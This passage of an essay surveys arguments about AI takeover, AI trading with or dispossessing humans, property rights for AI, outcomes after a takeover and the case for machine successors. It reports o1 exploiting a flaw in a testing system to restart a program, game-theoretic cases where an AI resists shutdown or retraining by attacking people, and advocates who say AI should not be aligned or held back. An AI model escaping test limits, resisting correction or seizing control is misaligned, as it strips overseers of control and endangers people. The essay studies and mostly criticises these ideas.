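If the land and light were worth 100 units to the AI and seizing them used up 20 units of resources, it would gain 80 units by seizing them, compared with 5 from trade. People could shift the balance toward trade by being more useful or harder to rob. But a more capable AI would probably value their work less and overcome their defences more easily.

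The argument also assumes that at least one AI would try to capture nearly all the sunlight. A less ambitious AI might stop at a few solar panels. Yudkowsky replies that a company would regard such a system as a failure and build a more ambitious one. As an example of the persistence that MIRI expects from capable AI, he cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 faced a target program that had failed to start. o1 found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the program and made it output the answer.

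This shows persistence at a task, which is not the same as wanting unlimited energy. An AI can try very hard to finish a task and then stop. But if there were many superintelligences, a single one with an open-ended goal could take everything unless the others stopped it.

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky argues the converse, that an AI that wanted humanity to live could easily spare the energy, even in a much smaller solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need around 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. On this view, people's survival depends on whether the AI cares about them and very little on their usefulness.

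### Would AIs trade with people?

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the common argument that AI wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. A million ants could live on about $3 of sugar a day, and for perhaps $5 they could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear pipes or inspect house foundations, which people find difficult. We don't hire them because we can't explain the job or agree on a price. AI will be able to talk to us, so that obstacle would disappear.

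Grace adds that even a creature with no skills can sometimes offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. But she accepts that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do things we can't.

Communication also matters less than her argument suggests. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, but mostly did so to give orders. People can train dogs, but they still own them, control their breeding and replace breeds that no longer suit them. Being able to make a deal helps the weaker side only if the stronger side cannot get more by force. An AI that wanted the whole planet would gain little from humans offering to move out of its way.

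### Property rights for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using the law to make peace more profitable than force. Companies now own AI systems and would want to switch off or retrain any with the wrong goals. A capable system would then have a reason to resist, and humans would have a reason to stop it before it could. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

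One proposal is to give advanced AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can already. A right not to be switched off would not be enough on its own, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it forever, and whatever it gave the AI would come at humans' expense. A contract not to destroy each other would not work either, because after a breach there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as a cure for cancer in return for some compute, and billions of these deals would give both sides something to lose if they came into conflict.

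The table illustrates this with an invented example of the AI's long-run payoff, where *T* is its gain from trading with humans.

| AI's choice | Humans keep the peace | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 3 + *T* | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Without trade, *T* is zero and the AI does better by attacking, whether or not humans attack. If *T* is 4 and humans keep the peace, the AI earns 7 by keeping it too and only 5 by attacking. Peace can then last, provided each side expects it to. An AI that thought humans were about to attack would still do better by attacking too, so the rights would reduce the danger but not remove it.

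They would also stop working if *T* fell below 2. This could happen as AI systems learned to do more for themselves, or if they found better uses for whatever they could seize, which would raise the payoff from attacking. Salib and Goldstein think humans will have something to trade for much longer than many people expect, but they say these rights are "not a panacea". The proposal seems most promising for systems that are about as capable as people or somewhat more capable. It gives much less protection against a superintelligence that can do everything for itself.

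A related argument is that people could keep their property even if they were no longer useful, because AI systems with property of their own might respect human property to protect their dealings with one another. If one of them robbed people, the others might wonder whether they would be next. This could protect people if many AI systems of similar strength relied on the same courts. But the systems could also agree on rules that protected only AI systems, much as European settlers respected one another's property while taking land from Native Americans. And if a single system became far stronger than the rest, it would not need shared courts to protect its property.

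Giving AI systems property before developers know how to align them is also risky. Roger thought that withholding strong property rights until then would help humans stay in power. Salib and Goldstein would grant such rights to partly misaligned systems because those are the systems humans most need to make peace with. But a system that spent its earnings on more compute could become strong enough to break that peace.

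### How much would a little care protect?

People with nothing to trade might still survive if an AI cared about them slightly. Yudkowsky's figures fit Christiano's argument that sparing humanity would take almost none of an AI's resources. An AI would let sunlight reach Earth if it valued human survival at more than 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the value of everything else it could do with the Sun's energy.

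The AI would have to care about humans in particular. As MIRI's essay points out, Arnault's whole fortune would cover only about two billion random $77 gifts, and there are far more possible things to spend $77 on. An AI with many small, arbitrary preferences would therefore be unlikely to have one for keeping us alive. But an AI trained on human writing and feedback would not get its preferences at random.

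Even so, an AI that cared a little about people might keep them alive without protecting their rights, as in the comparison with intelligent octopuses. If it gave humanity a billionth of the Sun's energy, that would be more than twice what Earth receives as sunlight. It could feed everyone and cure their diseases while still deciding where they lived, how many children they had and whether they owned anything.

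### Comparing outcomes after a takeover

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare what might happen if AI took over the main decisions in society. They think explosive economic growth would require this, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. They describe one good outcome and five bad ones.

| AI after the takeover | What happens to people |
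|---|---|
| Has good goals and can correct them | They survive and share in very rapid growth |
| Does not care about people | They die as it uses all resources for something else |
| Has a goal that leaves out something vital, such as fresh water | They die when it stops providing it |
| Has a goal that includes something deadly, such as an addictive drug | They die from getting it |
| Cannot correct its goals as side effects build up | Pollution, weapons or loss of purpose eventually destroy them or leave them powerless |
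| Stops working | They may be unable to run the machines that keep them alive |

The good outcome needs two things, so a bad outcome after a takeover has probability

*p*<sub>3</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>3</sub>) × *p*<sub>4</sub>,

where *p*<sub>3</sub> is the chance that the AI has the wrong goals from the start and *p*<sub>4</sub> is the chance that an AI with good goals cannot correct them later. If both are 50%, the risk is 75%. If both are 10%, it is still 19%. The formula treats every failure to correct a goal as eventually disastrous, which may be too pessimistic, since some mistakes would be small.

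Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a well-meaning planner would accept in return for faster growth. In their main case, AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, and the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If each doubling of consumption always added the same amount of welfare, the limit would be about 45%. It is so much lower in the main case because welfare there has a ceiling. With *C* as consumption, measured as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, welfare is

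2 × (1 − 1/√*C*),

which can never exceed 2.

The 0.28% figure also depends on how rich people already are. The published results imply a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum for survival, which already gives people 99.5% of the greatest possible welfare. Growth can then add almost nothing compared with what extinction would destroy. If people started at 50 times the minimum, which seems more realistic, the same formula would let the planner accept a risk of about 9%. Many published estimates of the danger from AI are higher than that, so the formula would still favor caution, but much less strictly than the 0.28% figure suggests.

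The good outcome Growiec and Prettner describe would not necessarily preserve anyone's property. An AI could aim to maximise total welfare, average welfare or the welfare of whoever is worst off. An AI maximising only the welfare of the worst-off person would take from the rich until everyone had the same. One maximising average welfare might keep the population small, possibly by killing people. They conclude that many people could do badly even if the AI's goals were good in principle.

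They also count permanent disempowerment as a disaster, but in their good outcome humans can no longer interfere with what the AI does. People would be extraordinarily rich for as long as the AI kept providing for them, but they would have no independent way to make it continue.

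## Whether human lives matter less if machines surpass us

People who lost their jobs, votes and property to machines would be much worse off, but that alone would not make their lives matter less. Some people think it would, and others think the end of humanity would be no great loss if better minds took our place. The first claim is about the worth of living people, while the second could be true even if every one of them mattered a great deal.

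### From usefulness to worth

The claim that superior machines would make people worthless usually rests on an argument like this.

1. Machines will do everything that people do, and do it better.
2. Nobody will then need people for anything.
3. Human lives will therefore be worthless.

The second step is doubtful, because comparative advantage could keep people useful even if they were worse than machines at everything. Even if the first two steps were true, the conclusion would need a further premise, that the value of a life depends on what the person can do for others.

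Better machines would not make people any less able, so they could make human lives matter less only by lowering our rank. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Kasparov did not become a worse player. His life could have lost value only if its value depended on his being the best. By that standard, most lives are already nearly worthless, because almost all of us are worse than someone else at almost everything we do.

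People easily slip into this way of thinking. In a December 2026 interview, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Elon Musk said many people resemble background characters in a video game, who have only a few lines of dialogue. The interviewer asked whether we should then welcome a superintelligence with more depth. Musk answered that AI already talks better than most people, but he did not conclude that it should replace them.

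A milder premise is that a life matters according to what it can feel or understand. Conscious machines might then matter more than we do, and a system that believed this might replace us. But the machines' arrival would not reduce anyone's capacity for pain or joy, so even on this view human lives would matter as much as before.

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) argues that once machines do most work, the labour that goes into a product will be a poor guide to its worth, and wages will no longer be a reliable way to share out what the economy produces. Ruan would instead measure value by how much something adds to people's lasting ability to flourish. People would then still count as the economy's beneficiaries, even when they no longer contribute labour to it.

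Ruan also distinguishes losing paid tasks from losing a valued role. A nurse whose hospital automates her job loses her salary, but she may also lose her colleagues, her status and the sense that she contributes something. Even if GDP rose and the government replaced her salary, those other losses could remain.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers human worth from the demand for labour, but it does not answer someone who thinks machines would flourish more than we do. Ruan assumes that human and planetary flourishing is what counts, but would revise the theory if credible evidence appeared that AI systems can feel.

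### The case for a successor

Most advocates of machine successors do not call people worthless. Some think of AI as our children. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) traces this idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who hoped in 1987 that people would take pride in machines that called themselves our descendants. Parents do not usually consider it a tragedy that their children will outlive and outdo them.

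Others appeal to evolution. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI took over and killed everyone. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes him as pointing out that humans succeeded earlier species, and calling it "kind of arrogant" to think that our form should last for ever. Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist", by analogy with "racist", for preferring humans to digital life. Some advocates expect AI to become morally better than us, and conclude that it would be wrong to hold it back or even to align it with human values.

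The evolutionary argument is weak by itself because it shows that one species often replaces another, not that the result is good. In *Doing the Most Good*, Peter Singer (2015) offers a more careful version. He observes that the rise of human intelligence was bad for chimpanzees and good for humans. Whether it was good overall depends on whether human lives go well enough to outweigh the suffering we have caused to animals. An impartial judge would assess our own replacement in the same way, by looking at the lives of everyone affected.

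Singer adds that the deaths of all existing humans would be a very small part of the loss that worries Parfit and Bostrom. On Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, eight billion deaths are less than a millionth of the total, and conscious successors might live the rest of those lives. Killing everyone would still be unacceptable, even though the worst outcome for humans might not be the worst for the universe.

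The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of all these hopes, thinks journalists have focused on only one of them. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes people who want newly built AI to replace us from people who want to become digital beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. The second group often rejects the first group's plan because they expect to be there to enjoy the future.

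People who hope to become humanity's successors by merging with AI may be wrong to expect that. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that people have never merged with their tools, even though surgeons could implant swords in our arms. For about ten years after a computer defeated Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. If merging with AI went the same way, a merged person would soon fall behind an AI that had no human part, and the successors would be AIs of that kind.

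### Musk's "bootloader" post

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and loads its main software. In a 2014 tweet, preserved by Quotewise, Musk hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought it increasingly probable that they were. On 5 October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

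*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some reactions to Musk's post. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying and concluded that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents the post more mildly, as a new version of an old warning from someone who still talks about the dangers of AI.

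The context makes Musk's bootloader post harder to interpret. President Trump had recently signed an order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", and Pearl (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* that Musk had adopted the term the day before. Another user then pointed out that Musk had been using it in 2014. Musk replied with the bootloader post, which may have been partly a joke about his own tweet. The metaphor doesn't settle what he meant either, because a computer normally keeps its bootloader for the next time it starts.

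Musk's later interviews count against the harshest reading. In December he said that humans should not bow out, and that his favourite future was that of Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where powerful AIs look after people and help them flourish. But some of his reasons for keeping humans depend on our being useful to machines. He wants humans as a backstop because nobody knows how robust digital minds are. In an October interview, which Huxiu also translated, he doubted that people could stay in control and hoped that a curious AI would see human civilization as a valuable specimen. Neither reason would protect people from an AI that had become robust and lost interest. His reply to Page, that he was on humanity's side, does not depend on whether AI needs us or finds us interesting.

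### Would a friendly AI freeze human values?

In an older argument on the forum LessWrong, a commenter claimed that a successfully friendly AI, meaning one committed to human flourishing as people now understand it, poses an existential risk that other AIs do not. The commenter argued that it would fix human values in place across the universe, so that nothing better could ever replace them. An unfriendly AI would mainly kill humans, which the commenter thought no great risk because humans are "on the way out in any case".

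Locking the future into the values of twenty-first-century humans is a real danger, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept this part of the argument. They call such a future "outright dystopian" and ask readers to imagine that an ancient society had frozen its morality for ever.

But an unfriendly AI could make its own values just as permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect most possible minds to have no interest in variety, so a superintelligence like that would use up the resources other civilizations needed and stop them from ever developing. Anyone who wants values to keep changing therefore has a reason to fear both kinds of AI. A friendly AI might even be the safer of the two if its makers gave it the goal of letting people keep revising their values.

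Another commenter asked which of the things the first one valued would still exist in the long term. If nothing we care about has to survive, it is hard to explain why the values that replaced ours would be better rather than just different.

### Why a rushed successor might be worth very little

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They object to doing it soon because they doubt that the first one people stumbled into would be a worthy heir. It might not be conscious. Even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with other conscious minds.

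An AI's goals could be as complicated as ours and still leave no room for anyone who feels. Soares imagines an AI that burns the living world for fuel and then covers galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The shows are all different, but nobody watches them, and the AI itself feels nothing. Humans would look just as single-minded to a machine that wanted only titanium cubes, because we would fill every galaxy with happy people and never set one aside for cubes.

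Alexander has similar requirements. He would be more willing to accept successors if they were conscious, distinct individuals who cared about art, science and philosophy. Any ambitious AI would study physics, because physics helps with almost every goal. It is less certain that an AI would care about music, since human music may be an accident of how our brains developed, and training an AI hard for one purpose might remove anything similar.

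The weak point in this case is the assumption that a successor's values would be close to random. Grace thinks AI may come closer to human values than that. A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion was doubtful, arguing that people came to care about strangers through a particular history. People first helped relatives, then those who might return the favour, and then learned that gossip would spread word of how they had treated others. An AI could learn to talk like someone who cares about strangers without having a similar history. But it might not need that history to end up with the same concern, and nobody has shown which outcome is more likely.

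### Keeping the choice open

Christiano treats the choice of a successor as a serious question and wants people to keep their options open while they work out the answer. He thinks people who compare AI to our children could just as accurately compare it to the corporations we create. Few people would be proud to leave the universe to an automated soft-drinks company, however successful.

An example with invented numbers shows the value of waiting. Suppose a future run by humans is worth 1, one run by a worthy successor is worth 2, and one run by an unworthy successor is worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that the first superintelligence is worthy.

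- Handing over now is worth 2*p* on average.
- Waiting until people can tell, and then handing over only to a worthy successor, is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*.

Waiting is better unless *p* is 100%. It might also be dangerous, because a war or a pandemic could destroy everything in the meantime. If that risk is *d*, waiting is still better as long as

*d* < (1 − *p*) / (1 + *p*).

Someone who gives the AI a 20% chance of being worthy should wait unless the risk is above about 67%. Even an optimist who puts the chance at 80% should wait unless the risk is above about 11%.

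The calculation assumes that people would eventually be able to recognise a worthy successor and would then step aside. If they would never give up power, waiting is worth only 1, and an optimist would do better to hand over now. Christiano and the advocates of rapid succession may disagree mainly about this assumption, since the advocates could say that no ruling group has ever judged the case for its own replacement fairly. The calculation also assumes that nobody would die in the handover.

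### Claims that no successor can cancel

Alexander tests the case for replacement by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill us and take the Earth. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and they are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. If a trick with microbes or a computer virus could stop them, he thinks we should use it, and he bets that even Page would agree. He does not consider this prejudice, just as he does not think Native Americans were racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

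On this view, people have basic rights to life, liberty and property, and a better mind has no more right to kill them than a worse one. Nothing the successors do with the world afterwards can compensate the dead, because the benefits go to somebody else. Another participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion pointed out that the opposite view would justify terrible crimes. The land that is now the United States supports far more people today than it did before Europeans arrived. If new lives could make up for killing, the colonists would have been right to kill the inhabitants to make room for them.

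A utilitarian can answer that killing almost never has such good results, and that people who expect it to are usually wrong. That is true of human history, but on this view, whether the killing was wrong depends on a forecast of its results. Most people think the colonists would have wronged their victims even if the killing had brought those good results.

Such rights protect individuals but not the species. They would not forbid a future in which humans had fewer and fewer children, lived comfortably and eventually died out while machines settled the galaxy. Alexander says he would be most willing to be replaced by an AI that did not want to do it by force. Consent would matter too, and the advocates of succession have not obtained it. Torres says practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want AI to take over. Torres cites no poll, but the people planning such a future are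 certainly a tiny minority.

### Dying out and being extinct

In 2025, Torres drew a distinction between going extinct and being extinct that clarifies much of this debate. Going extinct is the process in which people suffer and die, and being extinct is the state that follows, when nobody is left. Almost everyone agrees that a violent process would be terrible, but Torres finds three families of views about being extinct.

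On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about, so an empty world is no additional loss. On further-loss views, an empty world is an additional loss because it rules out everything people would otherwise have done and enjoyed. Pro-extinctionists think a world without humans would be better, either because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other species. Most of them, like the anti-natalists, would accept only an extinction that people chose.

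| What the AI does | Equivalence views | Further-loss views | Most pro-extinctionist views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone violently | Very bad, because of the suffering and deaths | Worse still, because the future is lost too | The killing is very bad, but the empty world is an improvement |
| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Bad only if death harms the person who dies | Very bad, because the future is lost | The killing is still wrong, but the empty world is an improvement |
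| Persuades everyone to have no children, by honest argument | Not bad | Still a very great loss | Good, or at least better than continuing |

The views differ most in the bottom row. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought that if everyone refused to have children it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres, who mostly holds an equivalence view, would not object if the choice were really free. Torres still worries about AI, because the last people alive would know that nothing would follow them, which could cause a despair that ordinary disasters do not.

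A worthy successor would change only some of these people's judgments about human extinction. It makes no difference to an equivalence theorist, because it does nothing for those who die. For a further-loss theorist, it depends on what would be lost. Machines could supply future happiness or finish a theory of physics, but they probably could not replace human singing, jokes and family celebrations, which the philosopher Samuel Scheffler includes among the things we would lose. A pro-extinctionist who wants humans to disappear because they think life is mostly suffering might be the most alarmed of all, since a galaxy full of new minds could suffer too.

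### Which disagreements are about facts

Whether a successor would be conscious is a question of fact, and for many people it is the most important one. If the successor felt nothing, Singer would have no reason to welcome it, since his argument depends on the wellbeing of those who replace us. He and Yudkowsky could then agree that replacement would be a disaster. It is less clear whether Sutton would agree, because he asks about intelligent life and does not mention feeling.

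It may be very hard to establish whether an AI system is conscious. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely connected with brain waves, which current AI systems lack, but that it might also come with any sufficiently complex processing of information. Talking to a system would not settle the question, because one trained on everything people have written about their inner lives could describe an inner life convincingly whether or not it had one.

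Christiano's case for waiting depends less on any moral theory than on three factual questions: what successors would value, whether they would take over by force, and whether people could change their minds after handing over power. Someone who knew for certain that the first superintelligence would be kind, creative and conscious would have much less reason to delay.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. Suppose everyone knew that the successors would be happy and wise and would remember us fondly, but would kill eight billion people in the course of replacing us. Someone who adds up wellbeing impartially could still judge that the world was better off. Alexander would still want to stop them, because he thinks the people they would kill have a right to live. The two would disagree about whether a benefit to one being can make up for the death of another,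 and no further facts about the successors could settle that.
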